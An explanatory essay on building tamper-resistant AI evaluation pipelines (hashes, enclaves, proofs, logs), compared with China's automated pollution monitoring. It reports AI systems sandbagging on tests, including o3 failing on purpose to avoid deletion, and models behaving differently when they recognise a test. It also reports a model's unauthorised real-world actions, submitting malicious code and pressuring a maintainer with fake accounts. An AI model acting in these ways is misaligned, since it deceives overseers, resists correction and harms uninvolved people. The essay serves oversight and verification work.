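An evaluation pipeline is the software and procedure that load a model, run the tests, score the answers and deliver the results. The developer usually controls all of it today. In a tamper-resistant pipeline, the developer would supply the model but could not change the tests, the scores or the record of what happened. If every run were also reported automatically to an outside body, nobody would have to guess how many runs were done to produce a published score.

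Researchers have built and tried most of the parts of such a pipeline, though no developer is known to run its safety tests this way from start to finish. The table shows one run step by step.

| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model | Testing one version and releasing another | Which version to submit |
| 2. The evaluator fixes and seals the tests | Changing the tests after a bad result, or training on the questions | Tests that are too easy, or weak elicitation |
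| 3. Both sides load their files into protected hardware | Swapping the model or the tests | Attacks on the hardware |
| 4. The tests run and software scores the answers | Rescoring answers by hand | A model that behaves differently because it recognises a test |
| 5. The hardware signs a statement linking model, tests and scores | Passing off a score from another model or test | Publishing only some of the signed statements |
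| 6. Every run, including failed and aborted ones, enters an outside log | Publishing the lowest of 20 runs, or delaying bad news | Private runs outside the pipeline |

### Committing to the model and the tests

The fingerprint in the first step is a hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and changing any one of them produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so the developer can publish the hash without revealing the model.

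Hashes might have settled the dispute over Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode by showing whether it ran on the same weights that Google had tested as Gemini 3 Pro. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because harmless changes also alter the hash, and developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) have the protected hardware compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. The hash should also cover the software around the weights, since a filter that blocks dangerous answers can affect a score as much as the weights do.

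Customers can't calculate the hash of a model that runs on the developer's computers. In the scheme that Schnabl and colleagues propose, the model therefore also runs in protected hardware when customers use it. The hardware loads only a model whose hash matches the audited model's, and it signs each answer together with the audit score.

The evaluator commits to the tests in the same way, by publishing a hash of the questions, the scoring code and the plan for the run. The plan states which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has at each question and how many times the test will run. The evaluator keeps the questions secret until it retires them, and anyone can then check that they match the hash.

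Hazard test questions need to stay secret because a developer who obtained them could train the model to fail or refuse exactly those questions, which would make it look safer than it is. This differs from a commercial benchmark, where leaked questions raise a model's score. Leaks are common, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models.

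### Inside the protected hardware

The protected hardware is usually a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other can share one:

1. The chip contains a secret signing key from the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise its signature.
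2. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the list with the hashes they expect. Most of the software is public, so either side can rebuild it from the source code and get the same hashes. Each also sends a random number that the signed report has to contain, so nobody can reuse an old report.
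4. If everything matches, both sides send their encrypted files. Code runs only after both have approved it.

Each side can also hide parts of its own code if the enclave restricts those parts to a list of basic operations that cannot send data out. At the end, the enclave signs an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a stated program ran on a stated model and gave a stated output.

These guarantees hold unless the owner of the computers and the chip manufacturer collude, or someone breaks the chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 chip's protections. This is a weakness if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then has physical access to the chips, just as city bureaus kept the keys to their stations after real-time reporting began. In the 2026 pilots that Trask and colleagues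 describe, Google supplied both the model and the cloud computers. Hosting the enclave with an unconnected company would separate those two roles.

### A log that includes unfinished runs

The signed results then go into a log in which each entry depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the record of run n, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting hash. If a developer deleted the seventh of 20 runs or edited its score, every later hash would change. The log would no longer match the copies held by outsiders such as the EU's AI Office.

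The pipeline has to start recording before the run begins. Trask and colleagues note that whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, and in *Attestable Audits* the enclave publishes a result only once the test has finished. Someone could therefore stop a run that was going badly, leave no score, and start again. If the log gives each run a number before the first question, a stopped run leaves a number with no result. A sensible rule would count an unexplained missing result as a failure to meet the limit.

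No log can record tests that a developer runs privately on its own machines, though these rehearsals are of limited use. In the earlier example, a developer that rehearsed 20 times would probably meet the 45 percent limit at least once, but its official run would still have only an 11 percent chance of meeting it.

Rehearsing the test helps a developer find a version that really scores lower, either because it is safer or just because it is bad at that kind of question. A developer could also officially submit the same model repeatedly. The outside body therefore needs to see every submission and judge the model by its average score over a preset number of runs.

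### How many answers have to count

China's automated network rejected any daily average based on fewer than 20 hours of readings, and an evaluation needs a similar minimum. Answers can go missing for innocent reasons, such as a crashed tool. But the developer supplies the code that runs the model, and could write it to crash whenever an answer looks dangerous. If all the missing answers would have counted as successes, then:

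reported score = (p − m) / (1 − m)

p is the true success rate and m is the share of questions with no answer. On a test of 500 questions, a model with a true rate of 50 percent succeeds on 250. If 50 of those successes disappear, it scores 200 out of 450, or 44.4 percent, and meets the 45 percent limit.

To rule this out, the evaluator would have to require valid answers to at least 91 percent of the questions. The air network's standard of 20 hours out of 24 is only 83 percent, which would let the score fall to 40. A safer rule for hazard tests is to count every missing answer as a success. The developer would then gain nothing from a crash and would have a reason to fix accidental faults. A result should also count as valid only if every planned run has finished and the developer has submitted every version it releases.

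### Three ways to check the computation

Enclaves are the most developed way to show which model and tests produced a score, but they require trust in the chip maker. Zero-knowledge proofs rely instead on cryptography, and let anyone with the proof file confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers the calculation uses.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration for test results. The software translates a model into a set of equations. The model answers the test questions normally, and the software then proves that each answer satisfies the equations for weights that match the published hash. The developer can combine the proofs and reveal only the overall accuracy. Because proving is slow, the paper suggests delivering the proofs after the answers, or letting an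 auditor demand them for randomly chosen answers.

The third method is to repeat a random sample of the test on trusted hardware. If a share f of the answers is false, repeating k of them will catch at least one with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the developer falsified 50 of the 500 answers, repeating 30 chosen at random would expose it about 96 percent of the time. If it falsified only five, the chance would be about one in four, but five answers can change the score by at most one percentage point. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same idea of checking a sample to the calculation behind a single answer. The developer commits to every intermediate step, and the checker asks to see one path through the calculation.

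Enclaves and proofs have both improved quickly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures enclaves on recent versions of the processors that normally run AI models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) present faster proof systems. Anthropic's system is called FlashProve. The table includes an older proof system, zkLLM, for comparison.

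| Method | Model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, compressed | About 48 times the price of running on a GPU |
| Enclave on GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 1.5 percent on four GPUs, 3 percent on eight |
| zkLLM proof | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per proof |
| Sable proof (Solberg) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
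| FlashProve proof (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 70 to 95 times |
| Checking one random path | Compared with zkLLM on Llama 2 | A few milliseconds to commit, and a 3.4-megabyte proof |

The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), about 48 times the GPU's 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues give a lower ratio of 21.7 in their summary because they compare the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. A test requiring 2 million tokens would take about 12 and a half days in the enclave, instead of less than three hours on the GPU.

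Compressing the model lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. A similar drop on a hazard test would favour the developer by making the full model look less dangerous than it is.

GPU enclaves avoid most of these problems. Asad and Grunseid made a fair comparison by running the same models on the same machine with the enclave protection on and off. Poorly configured software raised the slowdown to 30 or 40 percent. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

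In less than three years, proofs have gone from covering small models, such as a copy of GPT-2 in the work by South and colleagues, to covering Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights. Maverick is easier to prove than its size suggests because it uses only about 16 billion of those weights for any one token. Proofs are becoming affordable for ordinary question-and-answer tests. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving 500 answers of that length would cost about $32 and take one GPU about 13 hours. Tests in which a model works on a task for hours are much harder to prove. Sable has handled up to 16,384 tokens at once, and FlashProve up to 1,024.

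Both systems have gaps that matter for evaluations. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. At one proof per question, a 500-question test would reach that total in about 38 runs, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Sable also requires a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and that version's top choice for the next token matched the original's only 86 percent of the time.

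FlashProve hides the model's weights, but its standard proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks the whole reply, but by a looser criterion. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. On a hazard test, cutting replies short would be an easy way to get a model's successes scored as failures.

Repeating a sample takes little compute but gives less clear-cut results. The same model can answer the same question differently on different hardware because of tiny rounding differences, and one changed token can alter everything after it. The evaluator therefore can't treat every mismatch as fraud.

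All three methods can show that a result is genuine, but not that the developer has disclosed every result. A developer could attach a valid proof to the lowest of 20 scores and withhold the rest, so the log is necessary whichever method the evaluator uses.

### Looking for undeclared tests

Researchers who study AI treaties have considered how to detect undeclared computing. They assume that states will try hard to deceive each other, which is a tougher problem than a regulator normally faces with a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work, including evaluation results, from making sure that no undeclared work is taking place.

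Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. In one scheme they describe, states would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected by all sides, for confidential computations. They also recommend combining transparent infrastructure with secret test content. A jointly inspected centre would suit hazard tests because no developer would have sole physical access to the chips.

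Even a complete system of this kind would probably miss private rehearsals. Baker and colleagues consider work that uses thousands of chips for months, and deliberately exclude smaller activities. A developer can run a 500-question test on a tiny fraction of that computing power. For tests this small, a whistleblower programme is probably the most practical of the six kinds of verification they describe. They consider it relatively simple and ready to use, but its success depends on how many employees know about the tests and how loyal they are to the company.

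### What is in use in late 2026

Two pilots that Google DeepMind announced in August come closest to a complete pipeline (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In one, the research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, a group that develops benchmarks. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to try to draw out harmful content. Both pilots kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from the testers.

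In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the same software using only public material: GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. As OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, that trial did not protect anything either side needed to keep secret. The 2026 pilots did protect secrets, which is progress. But they used a small model from an older generation, and they were meant to preserve secrecy rather than to make Google disclose every run.

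The other systems are at an earlier stage. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes FlashProve as an open-source prototype. In June 2026, the company Tinfoil described an enclave where an auditor supplies the test and a laboratory supplies the weights. A proposed standard from another company, OPAQUE, would lock a model's weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

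Most outsiders have much less evidence. According to noze, the best evidence a company can normally show an auditor is an ordinary activity log, and Amazon's Bedrock service for running AI models leaves that log off unless the customer turns it on. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that no outsider can confirm that a developer tested the same system it released, or that the transcript of the test is complete.

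### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1, the level the best current audits reach, is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more unpublished information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less on trust. At AAL-4 the auditor checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company.

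They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers among them. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

A tamper-resistant pipeline would not move a company straight to AAL-4. It could give very strong evidence that a particular model got a particular score, but none about how the company makes its release decisions or what it does with models it uses internally. It would help with another of their recommendations, that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the system changes. A changed model has a new hash, so customers and regulators could see immediately that the old result no longer applied.

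### Developers' concerns

Developers worry most about losing their weights, which are expensive to produce and potentially dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Enclaves address this concern well because the weights can stay encrypted on the developer's own infrastructure. However, this arrangement, which is the safest for the weights, gives the developer physical access to the test hardware.

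Using several enclaves from different manufacturers involves a similar trade-off. Schnabl and colleagues note that it would let each party choose which manufacturer to trust, but one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

Secret tests also make it harder for developers to challenge a bad question or a scoring error. The evaluator can reduce this problem by supplying a mock version in advance, which the pilots' software allows, and by publishing the real questions once it retires them. Secrecy also benefits developers, because a good result is more convincing if they could not have seen the questions.

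The extra computing for enclaves adds a few percent to the cost of running the tests, so it is no longer a strong objection to them. Brundage and colleagues expect the total cost of auditing to rise with the level of assurance. Staff time and delayed releases may matter more to a developer than the computing. Proofs need not cause much delay, because the evaluator can report the scores immediately and supply the proofs later. A developer that released its model before the proofs arrived would have to accept that a failed proof could force it to withdraw the model.

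## Whether the Chinese results carry over to AI testing

Automatic reporting corrected a large error in the Chinese cities' figures. To expect the same from an automated evaluation pipeline, one has to accept six premises:

1. Most of the distortion arises between the instrument and the reader.
2. The quantity has a definition that doesn't depend on who measures it.
3. The judged party cannot alter what enters the instrument.
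4. Some independent measure can expose errors.
5. The operator of the instrument doesn't depend on the judged party.
6. The recipient wants the truth and can act on it.

Chinese cities didn't fully satisfy these premises either. Officials sprayed water at air intakes, and some cities gave contracts to the companies that ran their stations. But the contracts seem to have lowered readings by about 5 percent, while automation had raised them by about 35 percent. The result can therefore hold even when a premise partly fails, so it matters how badly each one fails for AI.

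### Where the distortion arises

In the Chinese cities, most of the error came from the reporting, since the analysers stayed the same when the readings jumped. Coal plants already sent their readings straight to the government, but the concentrations they reported rose once the government began checking the instruments, so some of the error there arose before the readings were sent.

Nobody has measured how much of the distortion in AI test results comes from reporting. Developers can choose which results to publish, and readers of safety reports could rarely tell if they did, but that doesn't show how often they do. How a developer runs a test could easily matter more than how it reports the results. In the earlier examples, publishing the lowest of 20 runs lowered a hazard score by about 7.5 points, but allowing one attempt per task instead of five lowered a score from 67 percent to 20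 percent.

A regulator could find out by repeating the Chinese experiment on old models. It would choose some published hazard scores at random, have the developer load the same model into the pipeline, and run the same test 20 times with the same settings. Then:

gap = average of the logged runs − published score

A large positive gap would mean that the developer had published unusually low scores. This experiment would be cleaner than the Chinese one in one respect, because a hash can prove that the model hasn't changed, whereas the air over a city changes every day. The developer also couldn't correct the published score afterwards. But the developer would need to have the old model and a full record of the settings, and a gap of zero would not show that the settings were good.

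### What a capability score measures

The definition of PM10 includes some conventions, such as the 10-micrometre cut-off, but everyone uses the same ones, so two competent technicians who sample the same air should get about the same number.

Two competent testers can get very different scores from the same AI model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from UK AISI, the government institute that tests leading models, adds bypassing a model's safeguards to the usual methods of eliciting its capabilities. It describes how much of a model's full capability an evaluation can reach as an open scientific question.

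If S(e) is the score with elicitation method e, the number a regulator needs is:

C = the highest S(e) that a determined user could achieve

A test gives S(e) for one method, which is normally a minimum estimate of C. Suppose a model scores 38 percent on a hazard test without tools, 52 percent with a search engine and 60 percent after some extra training. If the limit is 45 percent, the model passes only with the first method. A sealed pipeline could certify all three scores as genuine. Testers can also overstate a capability by refining their methods on the same questions they later use for scoring, so UK AISI uses separate questions for the two stages.

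Fixing the test method in advance makes it easier to compare models and prevents developers from choosing a weak method. The Air Pollution Index was full of arbitrary conventions, but it still allowed comparisons because every city used the same formula. A fixed method is less useful for a safety limit, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Unlike a better air pump, which doesn't add particles to the air, better software can make an unchanged model more capable. UK AISI therefore suggests further tests when a developer adds tools or when outsiders publish new elicitation methods. A pipeline would make those tests easier to arrange, but each new score would still be only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

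### Models that recognise a test

Air doesn't react to being sampled, so someone has to spray water or close a factory to change a monitor's reading. An AI model, however, can change its answers in response to the test itself, even if the developer wants an accurate result. To do this, the model must recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that then deliberately does worse than it could is "sandbagging".

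Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. It scored the answers using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

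These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether the answer changes its behaviour. There is some evidence that models distinguish tests from real use without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7.

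If recognition does change behaviour, it can create an improvement that exists only in tests. Let a be the share of test cases that a model recognises, T its rate of misbehaviour in those cases and R its rate when it takes a situation to be real. Then:

measured rate = a × T + (1 − a) × R

Suppose T is 4 percent and R is 20 percent. A model that recognises half of the tests will have a measured rate of 12 percent. If its successor has the same T and R but recognises 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate falls to 5.6 percent. The calculation is the same for a city that cleans the air only near its monitoring stations, except that the share of tests recognised, which corresponds to the cleaned area, grows with each new model.

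### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best way to measure the effect is to change what a model believes about its situation and keep everything else the same. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with OpenAI's o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning to remove or insert remarks about being tested, then counted how often it took covert actions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried a simpler change with Anthropic's newer Fable models, adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

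| Model | Change | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Remove reasoning about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% | Apollo Research |
| o3 | Insert reasoning about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% | Apollo Research |
| Fable 5.1 | Add the line about a benchmark | 57% | 53% | peralice |
| Fable 5.2 | Add the line about a benchmark | 34% | 7% | peralice |

The o3 results are good evidence that awareness can make a model look safer, because they show the effect in both directions. The Fable 5.2 result is more tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice tried only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in an earlier post.

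Other studies point the other way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. The tests presented agents with warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look more dangerous than they were.

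Telling the models only that they were in a test had no significant effect. Telling them the test's purpose had a large effect, positive if the stated purpose was correct and negative if it was false. The models that most often misidentified the purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, a model might mistake a blocked command for a test of its ingenuity when the testers want to see whether it stops.

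AI safety scores are harder to correct than pollution figures because a model's awareness that it is being tested can push a score either way. Chinese officials had reason only to lower their readings, so anyone who suspected an error knew its direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged such awareness to have shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, which matters more than how often awareness shaped them.

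### Deliberate underperformance

The clearest example of sandbagging comes from an artificial test in 2025, in which researchers gave o3 chemistry questions and a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recounts that the model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score. The note gave it an obvious reason to fail, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

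There is much less evidence of sandbagging in the hazard tests that developers actually use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a check of 800 randomly chosen transcripts from biological, chemical and cyber tests. Another model graded them for signs of sandbagging and gave none more than 1 out of 10. Finding no cases in 800 implies a true rate below about 0.4 percent if the grader catches every case, but the rate could be as high as 1.9 percent if it catches only one in five. Anthropic calls the check lightweight, and models can learn to underperform in ways that transcript readers won't notice.

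A sealed pipeline would not prevent or reveal deliberate underperformance by a model. Suppose a model could succeed on 50 percent of the tasks in a hazard test but fails a fifth of those on purpose. It scores 40 percent and stays under a limit of 45 percent. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the log contains all 20 runs. Averaging the runs gives a very precise estimate of the 40 percent score, but the model's true capability is 50 percent. Similarly, when officials in Xinyu sprayed water near a monitor, the analyser correctly measured what entered it.

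### Looking inside the model

Testers have an advantage over pollution inspectors because they can examine how a model arrived at an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester with enough access can also record a model's internal activity as it produces each word.

A model's internal activity can show awareness of being tested that its written reasoning leaves out. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found spoken awareness in 0.8 percent of cases with its Mythos Preview model and unspoken awareness in 6.5 percent. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. In one simulated conversation, a user who had become dependent on the model talked to it for many months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader, but the tool's output several times described the conversation as a scored exercise. The model behaved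 well in that case. In others, it apparently thought it was being tested and still did the wrong thing. These examples come mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

Testers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see what the model does, which is the closest equivalent to removing the cotton from a sampler. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

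Detecting sandbagging in this way is still unreliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and internal probes, it had identified one of them, but had missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but harmless habits such as double negatives also set them off.

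The exercise was deliberately hard because the first team was trying to fool the second, but a developer that wanted to pass a hazard test could do the same. More generally, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites findings that probes perform differently from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

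In the same exercise, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the test restored its full performance every time. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the method was poor at identifying sandbaggers. This hardly matters for a hazard test, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do and doesn't have to prove it was hiding anything. A testing pipeline could therefore include a short round of training before the final score.

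Training on other tasks didn't work, so the evaluator needs a correct example of the dangerous task itself, and it may not have one for the most worrying tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms on its own.

Written reasoning is becoming less informative as well. According to O'Brien, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80 percent of the time in UK AISI's tests, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised two models for what their reasoning contained, and a forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, suggests this as one cause, since it may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several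 properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening.

Sometimes an evaluator should report no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. China's network similarly rejects a daily average when too many hours of data are missing. A testing pipeline could label a test inconclusive when signs of test awareness exceed a set level, as long as the developer can't treat "inconclusive" as a pass.

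### What could take the satellite's place

Satellites were a good check on pollution data in China because they measured the same air by a different method and no Chinese official controlled them. AI tests have no equally good check, though several sources of evidence could provide a partial one.

Outside testers can repeat a developer's test, which would expose a score that came from a lucky run or weak elicitation. But the model may recognise the second test as easily as the first, just as two air monitors sprayed by the same water cannon would both give readings that are too low. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both studied a serious incident involving the model and agreed that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

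The incident itself is an example of another kind of evidence. UK AISI gave the model internet access for a hacking exercise in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

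The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weak excuse, because the model's justifications were invalid and in replications it often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its reasons.

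Incident reports are only as complete as the search behind them, and the developer usually does the searching. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting material requested by the outside evaluator METR, it found a fourth case in transcripts that the first search had missed. The request exposed the gap, but the records still belonged to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

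Data on how a model is used after release is the closest equivalent to the satellite readings, because it covers what the model does when nobody is testing it. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows that such data can reveal errors in safety tests, and OpenAI has begun tracking the difference. But OpenAI holds the data, whereas the satellite readings came from NASA. The data also arrives only after release, which is too late for the worst harms, and it covers only what people have asked the model to do. If no user has yet tried to make a weapon with it, the records contain no evidence about whether it could help.

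Economists in China could also look for statistical traces in the figures themselves. Something similar may be possible with multiple-choice tests. A model that knows nothing should get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If it scores significantly less, it must know some of the answers and be avoiding them. The test statistic is:

z = (s − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

Here s is the score and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions, a score below about 21.8 percent would be suspicious at the 5 percent level. Psychologists use the same idea to detect patients who fake memory loss.

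*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than systematically avoid the correct answers, so the test would have missed them. A cleverer model could evade it even more easily, because it could drop from 50 percent to below a limit of 45 without getting near the 25 percent expected from guessing. Like the discontinuity test, this one catches only crude manipulation.

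### Who runs the tests

The private operators of the Chinese stations were supposed to be independent of the cities, but some of the cities later became their customers. AI testing is even less independent, because developers still run most of their own tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, although it also used outside evaluators.

Those evaluators depend on developers for access more than for money. Apollo Research, which tests models for the leading companies before release, describes the current system as voluntary. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result could get less time with the next model or a more restricted version of it. A Chinese city had no such power, because it could not refuse to let the ministry measure its air.

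A government tester doesn't depend on fees. UK AISI also published an account of the July incident, which embarrassed both the developer and the institute. But companies still decide whether to give such a body access before release. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but the argument for it is sound. If a developer's testers suppressed a model's awareness of a test, outside evaluators can't check the results unless they can suppress it too.

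AI testing also has a conflict of interest that air monitoring doesn't, because the model being tested may help run the test. According to O'Brien, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug or operate the systems that evaluated them. Models often grade answers too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 judged bad behaviour more leniently when told that another copy of Claude was responsible. The difference was 0.1 points out of 10, far too small to distort most results, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by using a grader from another company.

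### Who could require automation

Beijing could impose automated monitoring because it had authority over the officials it was judging. It also had a reason to want accurate figures, since it was trying to regain public trust.

No government has that kind of authority over every leading AI developer. The EU's AI Office is the most plausible candidate, because it already has legal powers over companies that offer their models in Europe, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice must send it their relevant test results. Apollo Research suggests guidelines could spell out what access evaluators need under the code. Under the same guidelines, the office could accept a tamper-resistant pipeline as proof that a developer had reported every official run. A developer could still delay a release in Europe or keep a model for internal use, whereas a Chinese city couldn't leave the central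 government's jurisdiction.

The US Congress could go further than the state disclosure laws. O'Brien recommends that it consider funding outside evaluators and requiring secure access for them. Government departments could also demand automated test results from any company that wants to sell them AI. This would use their existing bargaining power but wouldn't bind developers that don't want government contracts.

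However, a government may not always want the truth. Chinese local regulators sometimes depended on growth from the plants they inspected, and a national government that wants its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals has a similar conflict of interest. The conflict may be weaker in the EU, because most leading AI developers are based elsewhere.

The recipient must also act on the figures. Beijing had real-time readings, but pollution around coal plants still rose again after its inspections. An AI regulator could make inaction harder by deciding in advance what each result will trigger, such as extra safeguards if a model's average score on a hazard test exceeds 45 percent. Many current limits, such as "expert-level assistance", are too vague for that. A firm numerical limit would give developers more reason to manipulate the test, as the blue-sky threshold did for Chinese cities,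 so the regulator would need the pipeline in place before the limit took effect.
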